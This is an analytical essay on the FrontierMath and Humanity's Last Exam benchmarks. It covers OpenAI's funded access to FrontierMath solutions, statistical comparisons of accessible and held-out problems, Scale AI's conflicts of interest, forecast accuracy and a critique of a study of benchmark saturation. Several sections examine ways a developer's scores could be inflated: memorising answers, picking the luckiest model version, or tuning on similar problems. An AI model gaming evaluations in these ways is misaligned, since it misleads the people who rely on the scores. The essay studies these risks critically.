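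Others were less surprised. One contributor replied to the post that anyone reading between the lines could see the project obviously had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the natural guess. This mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and on reflection was glad to have stayed.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to make such arrangements public from the start. It defended working with industry sponsors, arguing that this gives a benchmark more influence in the field.

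Having developers run the test has an advantage if the aim is to find out what the best models can do. A developer can usually get better results from its own model than an outsider can, and it can afford to. A commenter on the forum post estimated that OpenAI's run of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles had cost around $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI but two or three salaries at Epoch AI.

Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean community's chat forum that people were being "way too hard" on Epoch AI, although he agreed that it had made a huge mistake. He pointed out that until recently most benchmarks were public, so any company could train on them, and that OpenAI itself had made one of the standard tests for computer-checked proofs. Compared with those public benchmarks, FrontierMath was unusually well protected, even though one developer had most of the answers.

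It is less clear that Epoch AI had to take OpenAI's money. At the rates in the forum post, fees for 300 problems would have cost between $90,000 and $300,000, though staff and reviewers would have added a good deal. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving had given Epoch AI $4.1 million in general support that April. A participant in the Lean discussion also mentioned a $9 million fund from XTX, a trading firm, for benchmarks and similar work. But Epoch AI approached other funders first, and general support also has to cover its other work.

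Epoch AI has since worked for most of the leading developers. Its listed clients include Google DeepMind and xAI, which hired it to evaluate models, and Anthropic, which hired it for a small pilot of a new benchmark. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. Donations are still its main source of income, and Coefficient Giving alone had granted it about $48 million by October 2026.

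The best evidence of Epoch AI's independence is that it has published results its clients can't have liked, such as the low score for o3. It also reported that Grok 4 solved only one Tier 4 problem in a test that xAI had paid for. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement for that test and says it publishes all results regardless of performance.

Epoch AI's terms have also improved. It sells access to the programs that check solutions to a newer collection of unsolved problems, and it commits to offering that access to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive rights. OpenAI is a client here too. If Epoch AI had offered FrontierMath on these terms in 2024, there would have been little to complain about.

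### How access could raise a score

The crudest method would be to train a model on the problems and solutions until it memorised the answers. Even the forum post's writer doubted that OpenAI would do this, because memorisation would make a hard test useless to the company for measuring progress.

A more plausible worry is that OpenAI could use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it has ten trial versions, each able to solve half of all problems of this kind. Some will happen to do better than others on the 237 problems in the accessible set, so the best of the ten will probably score about 55% on them. If OpenAI releases that version, its published score will be about five points higher than it would get on new problems, even though nobody trained it on anything from the exam.

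OpenAI could also have used the written solutions to test other tools. Developers sometimes train a second model to judge each step of the first model's reasoning. Such a judge is difficult to test on very hard mathematics, and a few hundred new problems with expert solutions would help. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* raises this possibility but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company had built o3.

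One commenter doubted that this was worth much, since OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for the purpose, or hire mathematicians to write new ones with only a short delay. That seems right for a company of OpenAI's size, but problems written for OpenAI would not be the ones Epoch AI used to rank everyone's models.

### Comparing the problems OpenAI could and could not see

If access had helped, OpenAI's models should do better on problems whose solutions the company had than on the rest. Epoch AI published this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. It gave percentages, from which one can work out the number of problems:

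| | Private problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1-3, OpenAI had the solutions | 237 | 123 | 52% |
| Tiers 1-3, solutions held out | 53 | 22 | 42% |
| Tier 4, OpenAI had problems and solutions | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| Tier 4, problems and solutions held out | 20 | 11 | 55% |

In Tiers 1-3 the model did ten points better where OpenAI had the solutions. In Tier 4 it did 30 points worse.

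A gap of ten points could easily arise by chance. The model solved 145 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1-3. If 53 of the 290 were picked at random, on average 26.5 of them would be problems the model solved. The real held-out set had 22. A random pick would be at least this far from the average, in either direction, about 22% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

For Tier 4, the same exercise means drawing 20 problems at random from 48, of which 18 are solved. The average draw contains 7.5 solved problems, and the held-out set had 11. A random draw lands at least that far from the average about 7% of the time, which makes this result more surprising, but 7% is still above the 5% cutoff that researchers usually use. Epoch AI likewise reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

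Across the two parts, chance alone would give an expected 34 solved problems among those held out (26.5 plus 7.5). GPT-5.4 Pro solved 33.

This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the held-out sets are so small. In Tiers 1-3, the gap would have to reach about 17 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a five-point advantage from choosing the luckiest of ten versions would nearly always go undetected. The usual margin of error on the ten-point gap runs from about four points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the accessible ones.

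The figures rule out wholesale memorisation. A model that had learned all 237 stored answers would have scored close to 100% on those problems, even where the answer key was wrong, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52%. It failed 21 of the 28 Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

The comparison also depends on the two sets being equally hard, which they may not be. According to Montti, Glazer said in January 2025 that Epoch AI was choosing the held-out problems at random from a new batch it was about to add. If Epoch AI made the final set this way, those problems are a fair sample of the new batch but not of the whole exam. The new batch could have been harder than the older problems, which would produce a gap even if access gave no advantage. It could also have been easier, which would hide an advantage from access.

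The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier for AI than the others. Over two runs in October 2025, the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems. Epoch AI notes that five of them were held out, more than the three or four one would expect. With so few problems, this could easily be luck.

Wrong answer keys also complicate the comparison, which Epoch AI made three months before it corrected the exam. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Pro could solve 85% of the sound problems in Tiers 1-3 and none of the faulty ones. If 39% of the accessible problems and 51% of the held-out ones were faulty, it would have scored 52% and 42%, which were its actual scores. These shares are invented but consistent with the number of errors Epoch AI later found.

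Testing models from other companies could show whether the held-out problems are harder, because those companies had neither set of solutions. If a Google or Anthropic model also did ten points worse on the held-out problems in Tiers 1-3, the gap would come from the problems themselves. If it scored the same on both sets, OpenAI's access would look more suspicious. Running this check on the corrected exam would be better still.

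This kind of comparison cannot detect tuning on similar problems. Someone who has read all of Tiers 1-3 knows which topics come up and what the answers look like, and could commission thousands of new problems in the same style. Training on them would raise a model's score on both accessible and held-out problems. Whether this counts as cheating is debatable, because the model would have become better at such mathematics. But the score would exaggerate its general mathematical ability, and other developers, who have only a dozen public samples, could not prepare as well.

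Developers have reached the top without access to the solutions. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than every OpenAI model that Epoch AI had tested, and in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on both parts of the corrected exam. These results don't show that OpenAI's scores would have been as high without the solutions.

Access can explain very little of the latest models' Tier 4 scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems that remained after the correction. Epoch AI had removed seven problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remained, and Astra solved at least 12 of those. The only exception would be if OpenAI obtained the held-out problems after March, for instance during the data audit, but nothing suggests that it did.

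### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI both put their names on the original call for questions for HLE, and the $500,000 in prizes was public. Contributors could therefore decide whether they wanted to work with Scale AI.

But Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it supplies labelled and curated training data to AI developers. Fortune (2025) names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Google and OpenAI had some of the highest scores on the leaderboard Scale AI published. More than 70 of the paper's authors worked at Scale AI, including its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. They declared no competing interests when the paper came out in *Nature*, which is hard to reconcile with the company's business.

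This interest would not obviously favour any particular developer. A company that sells expert-written data benefits from a famous exam that shows models still lack expert knowledge, whoever made the models. The company also gains publicity. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that in June 2025 HLE was the first leaderboard featured on Scale AI's website, and that OpenAI and Google had both used the exam in reports on their models.

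Scale AI also recruited HLE's reviewers from Outlier, its own platform for hiring experts. People on such platforms write and check training data for AI companies. A reviewer who had seen HLE's questions might later innocently write similar ones for a developer. There is no evidence that this happened, and the risk matters mainly for the private set, since most of the questions were about to become public.

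The conflict sharpened in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion. Wang left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept his seat on Scale AI's board. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), Meta's shares carry no votes. Scale AI's other customers were still uneasy. *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that Google and OpenAI began to phase out their work with the company.

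Meta's investment cannot have influenced the questions in the main exam, because the organisers had finalised them in April. It could have influenced anything Scale AI did afterwards, such as looking after the private questions or helping to write new ones for HLE-Rolling. Most of the high scores from 2026 come from the developers or from Artificial Analysis, so Scale AI no longer has much control over the published scores.

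The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit and does not sell data. It has a link to one developer through Hendrycks's conversation with Elon Musk, whose company xAI later used Grok 4's HLE score to promote the model. This link is much weaker than Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI.

HLE gives all developers equal access, but it does so by showing everyone the answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam's publication separately, because their developers had access to the questions. The early results do not suggest that having the answers online raised every score. Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, scored 7.8%, about the same as o1, which the organisers had used to help filter the questions before anyone could have trained on them.

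HLE's private set could test for contamination better than FrontierMath's held-out problems, since Scale AI describes the private questions as equal to the public ones in quality and difficulty. But in August 2025, when GPT-5 led the public leaderboard, Scale AI was reporting no scores on the private set. Epoch AI was secretive in 2024, but it has published enough for outsiders to check whether OpenAI's access made a difference.

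## How long the exams were expected to last

Mathematicians who had seen FrontierMath's hardest problems thought AI would need years to solve them, and Epoch AI wrote that some might take decades. Models had solved nearly all of the hardest problems by September 2026, less than two years after the exam first appeared. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much more accurate, and several predicted faster progress than occurred, including the one HLE's makers gave for their own exam.

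### What mathematicians expected

When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, its hardest problems were in Tier 3. Terence Tao thought these might hold AI up for several more years, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news story. The best score on Tiers 1-3 is now reportedly about 94%, or about 17 misses on the 285 private problems. Tier 3 makes up about a quarter of Tiers 1-3, so even if all 17 misses were in Tier 3, the model solved roughly three-quarters of that tier within two years of Tao's remark.

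Around the same time, Epoch AI asked Tao and three others when AI might do mathematical research without human help. Tao thought this very unlikely within three to four years. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years. He gave little weight to colleagues' claims that AI would never be able to do certain things, because strong chess players had once told him the same about computers. These forecasts are about research, so high scores on FrontierMath don't refute them, and neither period has ended.

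The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 had a better idea of how good AI was becoming. In May 2025 Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to finish the new tier. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that writers earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level problem, and it found the answer in about ten minutes. The group eventually found ten problems the model could not solve, but people were already discussing a "tier five" of questions that even the best mathematicians couldn't answer.

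Tier 4 therefore had a filter somewhat like HLE's, and its first scores were low partly because the writers had kept problems that a model of the time failed. When the tier launched in July 2025, all the models together had solved only three of its problems, relying on correct assumptions that they did not fully justify. According to 量子位, Epoch AI once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

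Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań who wrote one of the problems, expected much faster progress. His solution filled 13 dense pages, and he doubted that any mathematician could solve all 50 problems. But in September 2025 he told Research in Poland (2025) that AI would solve most of them within two to three years. Nine months later, in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved about nine-tenths of the private problems.

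By 12 September, models had solved every problem in the corrected Tier 4 at least once. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one, which Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote. Pantone said that earlier models had found numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own. The remark about decades was therefore wrong for every problem except possibly the seven that Epoch AI removed because of errors.

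### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Phan and colleagues thought it "plausible" in early 2025 that models would exceed 50% on HLE by the end of the year. The best model used to filter the questions had scored 8%, but they had seen other benchmarks go quickly from near zero to near perfect. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.3% without tools and 45.8% with them. The first score above 50% without tools came in March 2026, about three months late. The miss was small, since they had said only that this was plausible, but they did expect faster progress than occurred.

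Forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier finding on three older benchmarks, including MMLU. Both subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, had underestimated AI's progress on all three.

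Forecasts for FrontierMath in a survey by AI Digest were much more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Most of the 421 respondents worked or studied in AI, and few had more than five years' experience. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

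The forecasters' combined median was nearly exact partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% while the survey was open. The leaderboard counts in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggest that about a third of the forecasters answered before the announcement and two-thirds after it. The median was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it, and the two errors offset each other. The forecasters judged their uncertainty fairly well. Of the 132 who gave a range they were 80% sure of, 76.5% were right that it contained the result.

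The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had also been too optimistic. In May 2025 this researcher expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve both kinds would score 75%. The researcher later named two mistakes. One was assuming that the difficulty tiers neatly separate what AI can and cannot solve. They do not, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The other was reading too much into o3's sudden jump. The 2026 audit suggests a third reason, which nobody knew at the time. It found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1-3, so probably no model could have scored 75%.

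Bettors also expected too much after o3. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* closed early, on 12 February, when its 14 traders put the chance of a score of 50% or more at 59%. By October bettors had become more doubtful. Traders in a related market, listed in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, put the chance of any model exceeding 40% before 2026 at only 34%. The year's best score was 40.7%, or 118 of the 290 private problems, two more than a score of 40% requires.

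These markets were small and did not always agree. In the same October listing, another market's forecast for the year's top score was 46.4%. Traders thought the top Tier 4 score would most likely fall between 10% and 20%, and it did. Gemini 3 Pro led at the end of the year with 19%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% the following month.

### What the models of 2025 could reach

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI based his October 2025 forecast on his repeated runs of existing models. GPT-5 had solved 46% of Tiers 1-3 at least once in 32 attempts, and all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved 57%.

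Burnham reasoned that if any current model can solve a problem even once, the next generation will probably solve it reliably. This reasoning works for FrontierMath because its answers are hard to guess. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, random guessing would get almost every question right at least once in 32 tries, so one correct answer wouldn't show that a model could solve the problem.

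The first doubling of GPT-5's attempts added 5.4 points, but each later doubling added about a point less than the one before, and the last added 1.5. If that trend continued, the next doubling would add perhaps half a point, and further doublings would add nothing. If every doubling had added 5.4 points, GPT-5 would have approached 100% after 13 doublings, or about 8,000 attempts. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, showed the same pattern of shrinking gains over 16 runs. Its last doubling added 4 points, so the next three might add 3, 2 and 1, or 6 in all.

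Burnham then estimated how much of the exam all the existing models could ever solve between them. He started from the 57% they had already solved and added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. He had no good way to predict the other models' gains, so he assumed they could add as much as ChatGPT Agent, another 6 points, for a total of 70%. He assumed none of these gains would overlap, so the real limit was probably lower.

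The other 30% could include faulty problems as well as hard ones. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and in October it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Burnham assumed 10% to be cautious, which left 20% of the exam as sound problems that existing models could not solve. The same figure appeared on Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which had 293 forecasters and resolved as "No". One reason listed there against a high score was that the "error rate is probably 10%".

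The real rate for Tiers 1-3 was about four times as high, at 43%. The table shows what this could do to Burnham's estimate in the extreme case where a model could never get credit for a faulty problem:

| Share of Tiers 1-3 | Burnham's estimate | If 43% could never earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Already solved at least once | 57% | 57% |
| Solvable with more attempts | up to 13% | 0% |
| Faulty | 10% | 43% |
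| Sound but out of reach | 20% | 0% |

An error rate of 43% would not prove that models had solved every sound problem by October 2025, because models can get credit for some faulty problems. But the estimate could fail at a lower error rate, since each extra percentage point of faulty problems that can't earn credit takes a point away from the 20% of the exam that Burnham thought out of reach. If 20% of the exam could never earn credit, sound problems that were out of reach made up only 10%, and if 30% could never earn credit, there were no such problems.

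GPT-5 Pro's results on Tier 4 suggest that the truth is well short of the extreme case, at least for the hardest problems. It solved only one more problem after the correction than before, so most of the faulty problems in that tier must have been too hard for it anyway. Another 32 runs of GPT-5 on the corrected Tiers 1-3 would show how many of its failures in 2025 were due to wrong answer keys.

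Burnham had GPT-5 attempt each of ten unsolved problems a hundred more times, but this check could not have revealed an error in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model's correct answers are marked wrong every time. A better clue would be whether GPT-5 kept giving the same rejected answer.

The check would also miss problems that GPT-5 had a very small chance of solving. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem that takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve such a problem about once in a thousand attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. If all ten problems had been like this, a hundred more attempts at each would have produced no solution about 38% of the time.

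The 70% limit applied only to models that existed in October 2025. For future models, Epoch AI extended the trend in past scores and projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026. Burnham found this believable because models had collectively solved almost that share of the problems already. The projection came true in June, when Fable 5 scored 87%, but only because Epoch AI corrected the exam that month. On the old version, the record was still 52.4%, and a perfect model might not have scored much above 57%.

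### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third in the 2025 survey. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, for which she gave her forecast about a week before the o3 announcement. She predicted a score of about 80% on FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 at the end of 2026. The best reported score is 14 points higher, though it comes from the corrected exam.

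The forecasts for Tier 4 were much further off. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* asked for the highest score by the end of 2026. Its traders gave these chances:

| Best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 30-40% | 4% | 3% |
| 40-50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50-60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60-70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70-80% | 22% | 27% |
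| 80-90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

In September Astra scored 97.6%. The traders had raised their forecasts a little between February and May, after GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, but they thought a score of 90% or more was as unlikely as before. Under the market's rules, an updated exam from Epoch AI would count if it was of comparable difficulty. The traders could therefore have allowed for a correction, although in February nobody outside Epoch AI had much reason to expect a large one.

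People betting real money on Polymarket's *AI model scores 90% on FrontierMath benchmark before 2027* were less doubtful. In mid-May they put the chance at about 23%, but their market did not specify Tier 4. Epoch AI had just announced that its review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Wrong answer keys probably accounted for much of the models' "current ceiling around 52%", which the commentary on the market still attributed to the difficulty of research-level mathematics.

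Traders in longer-range markets also underestimated how fast scores would rise. In October 2025 one market's forecast was a score of 95% in 2031, but the best score on Tiers 1-3 came within about a point of that in 2026. In December Manifold traders gave a 55% chance of a score above 85% before 2028, and Fable 5 passed 85% on the corrected exam 18 months before that deadline. Traders quickly changed their minds after the correction, and by June those in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* market put the chance of a score of at least 80% on Tier 4 at 98.9%.

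### Faster models, corrected questions or different conditions

The mathematicians' forecasts missed mainly because models improved faster than expected, rather than because Epoch AI corrected the questions or the test conditions changed. Epoch AI left at least 29 of Tier 4's private problems unchanged, and models had solved all of them at least once by September 2026. At launch, models had solved only three problems in the whole tier, so they solved at least 26 of the unchanged problems for the first time in the next 14 months, which corrections can't explain.

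The corrections matter much more to the Manifold traders' error, because the traders expected rapid progress. Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4, and Epoch AI had corrected at most 12 of those. If Astra had failed all 12 in their old form and the seven problems that Epoch AI removed, it would have solved at least 28 of the original 48, or 58%, slightly below the traders' middle estimate in May. If the errors had made no difference, it could have solved as many as 47. Epoch AI called the errors it had flagged fatal, so Astra's score on the original exam would probably have been closer to the lower figure, and the traders may have judged the models' progress about right.

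Cotra also forecast a broader measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The top score was 154 when she wrote, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it had reached 166 by September 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had set the earlier score in November 2025, so the top score rose 12 points in nearly ten months, or about 15 a year. If the scale has stayed the same, AI in general improved as fast as people following the trend expected. FrontierMath scores rose faster because of the corrections and because Astra is especially good at mathematics.

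Wrong answer keys can also make a forecast seem to have overestimated the speed of progress. Between 15% and 26% of HLE's keys may be faulty. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.3%, but it may have answered between about 45% and 52% of the questions with correct keys correctly, depending on how many keys are faulty and how often it happened to match a wrong one. Phan and colleagues' forecast was therefore closer than it appears from the published scores.

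Test conditions usually changed scores by only a few points, too little to explain the large misses but enough to decide a close forecast. For people who took the 2025 survey after o3, the starting point was OpenAI's score of about 25%, but the question depended on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. This may be one reason their median was too high. In the end-of-2025 market on Tier 4, Gemini 3 Pro's 19% fell in the 10-20% range, but it had lost three problems to technical errors. If it had solved one of them, it would have scored 21%, and traders who bet on 20-30% would have won.

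## What a study of sixty benchmarks found

FrontierMath lasted less than two years. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks, including FrontierMath and HLE, to find out what makes some last longer than others. By their measure, 29 of the 60 can no longer reliably separate the best models. Older and smaller tests are the most likely to have reached that state, though the finding about small tests follows partly from the study's own formula. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no measurable difference. Neither did keeping the questions private, but only four of the tests were private.

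### How the index works

The study gives each benchmark a saturation index between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the top models' scores are so close that chance could easily explain the differences. The calculation uses only the best score, the fifth-best score and the number of questions.

It starts from the standard error, which is roughly how much a model's score would change on another test of the same length with similar questions. For a score s on n questions, the usual formula is √(s(1 − s) ÷ n), so a model that scores 90% on 285 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root, which treats 285 questions as if there were about 17 and raises the standard error to 7.3 points. They do this because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and under the usual formula the largest would hardly ever look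 saturated.

The next steps compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first-place and fifth-place scores, measured in standard errors. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index S is 1. S falls to 0.37 when R is 1 and to 0.02 when R is 2. In the study, saturation is low when S is below 0.3, moderate from 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

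The best score on the corrected FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 is reportedly about 94%. If the fifth-best is 89%, s(1 − s) is 0.0564 for the best model and 0.0979 for the fifth, a total of 0.1543. The 285 private problems count as √285, or 16.9, so the standard error is √(0.1543 ÷ 16.9), or 9.6 points. The five-point gap is about half of that (R = 0.52), and the index is exp(−R²), or 0.76, which is barely high saturation. If the fifth-best score were 87%, the index would be 0.61, which is moderate.

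In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, five models score 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2% on Tier 4's 41 private problems. The top and bottom scores are 24 points apart, so the index is 0.18. Replacing the lowest score with GPT-6.1 Sol's reported 100% raises the index to 0.27, which still counts as low saturation even though no future model can score above 100%. The index depends on how well a test separates the current top five models and doesn't measure how much room is left for better ones.

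The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the study uses the best score so far as its estimate of the highest score a benchmark allows. The leading model is therefore always at this estimated limit, however low its score. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 because its top five models are about one point apart, even though they score only around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues say this looks more like stagnation than a finished task, but LiveBench is still one of the 29.

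HLE shows how quickly stagnation can end. At the start of September 2026, four Anthropic models had scored between 63.6% and 65.0% with tools, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored 60.0%. The index for those five is 0.77. Anthropic's next two models then scored 67.7% and 74.2%. If they replace the two lowest of the five, the index falls to 0.28, close to the 0.22 the study calculated from earlier scores.

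Faults in a test can also make scores stagnate. Akhtar and colleagues cite the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. Wrong answer keys may also have kept models' scores close together on the old FrontierMath.

### What the study found

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that were text-only, appeared in at least five reports, and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards. They then added others for variety, such as more multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

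Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 were in the very high group. The study then compared different kinds of benchmark:

| Kind of test that might last longer | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 4 private, 56 public | No measurable difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No measurable difference |
| Not built from templates | 46 without templates, 14 with | No significant difference |
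| Multilingual | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but 16 months newer on average |
| No documented faults | 20 without, 40 with | Less saturated, but 21 months newer on average |
| Written by experts | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert tests less saturated at similar ages |

Widely cited benchmarks were more saturated, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for age. In a statistical model of all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation.

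### How strong the evidence is

Part of the link with test size comes from how the index is calculated. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%, the index is 0.89 for a test with 100 questions and 0.32 for one with 10,000. The study would therefore have found some link with size even if large and small tests had the same spread of scores. The advice to write more questions is still sound, because a larger test measures small differences more precisely.

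Using the square root of n also matters a great deal. The next table compares the study's formula with the usual standard error. Most scores come from the study, but those for GPQA Diamond and Tier 4 come from OpenAI's September table, and the row for Tiers 1-3 uses the assumed 89%. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

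| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, 1st to 5th | Index, study's formula | Index, usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 | 285 | 5 | 0.76 | about 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
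| HLE | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 24.4 | 0.18 | under 0.01 |

The usual standard error is always smaller than the study's, so using it could only lower the number of saturated benchmarks from 29. In the paper's check, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18%) stayed in the same band after this change, though most of the others moved only to a neighbouring band. The ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated. The usual standard error, though, is probably too small, because it ignores differences in test conditions, which can easily move a score by several points.

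The study's formula also conflicts with some of its own descriptions. Akhtar and colleagues treat two scores as statistically alike if they are less than 1.96 standard errors apart. Their formula puts the gap among HLE's top five models at 1.23 standard errors, so the models count as alike, yet they write that HLE "retains strong discriminative power". The description is more accurate here, because the gap is 11 points on 2,500 questions, which is nearly nine standard errors by the usual formula.

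The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The 43% may be more striking, since it means many tests had stopped separating the top models within two years.

Akhtar and colleagues think age matters because developers keep optimising their models for the same fixed tests. That is plausible, but older tests may just be easier, since a test written in 2019 only had to be hard for the models of 2019. The study's statistical model had no measure of difficulty, so it could not separate these explanations. It accounted for 88% of the variation, but a model with that many inputs can fit 60 benchmarks well and still predict a new one badly.

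Four private benchmarks are too few to show much. If 29 of 60 tests are saturated, a random pick of four will include no saturated tests about 6% of the time. So even if none of the four private tests had been saturated, a simple count would not have met the usual 5% standard for significance. The study's result is still believable, since FrontierMath was private and became saturated anyway, and Epoch AI found no significant difference between the problems OpenAI could see and those it couldn't.

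The finding about expert-written tests is also tentative. Crowdsourced tests in the sample were older on average, which makes a fair comparison difficult, and experts wrote both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, which are now saturated. The paper's examples of expert tests that lasted include ARC-AGI, but by September 2026, five models in OpenAI's table scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on the original version, ARC-AGI-1. Even if that test had 1,000 puzzles, its index would be about 0.92, so expert writing may have delayed saturation but didn't prevent it.

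Regular updates don't guarantee a low index either. Akhtar and colleagues recommend them, but LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new questions and still have a high index. New questions protect against memorisation, but if they are no harder than the old ones, the scores will stay close together.

### How quickly models use up new tests

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) used a simpler rule. It collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used in official reports up to August 2025, and counted a benchmark as solved once a model from any of the three companies had scored at least 80%. By this rule, models had solved 27. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, eight dated from 2024, and two were older tests of video understanding. Models had therefore solved every text-only benchmark in the sample from before 2024.

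The paper also concludes that models had solved nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, but its own numbers don't support this. Ten benchmarks from before 2025 were still unsolved. At least 15 of the 52 dated from 2025, so at most 37 were older, and models had solved at most 27 of those, or 73%. Most of the ten were only about a year old, though, and Deveci and Ataman expected models to pass many of the remaining tests within one or two years.

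A fixed 80% mark is easier to understand than the saturation index, but it doesn't account for errors in the answer key. A perfect model might have scored only about 57% on the old FrontierMath Tiers 1-3, too low to count as solving it. HLE is still unsolved at 74.2%, and may remain so if a quarter of its official answers are wrong.

Deveci and Ataman also noticed that developers tend to stop reporting scores on a test once their models do well on it. The newest models may therefore be missing from the leaderboards of old benchmarks. This is a problem for anyone studying those benchmarks, including Akhtar and colleagues, because a leaderboard may show a gap between the top five models that the newest ones would have closed.

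The usual response is to make the next test harder. El Filali and Bedar argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that the life of a benchmark has shrunk from years to months, but they don't measure this. They recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. They also cite Ofir Press, a creator of the original SWE-bench, who suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold. The best scores on HLE and FrontierMath started below 10% and passed 50% within about a year and a half.

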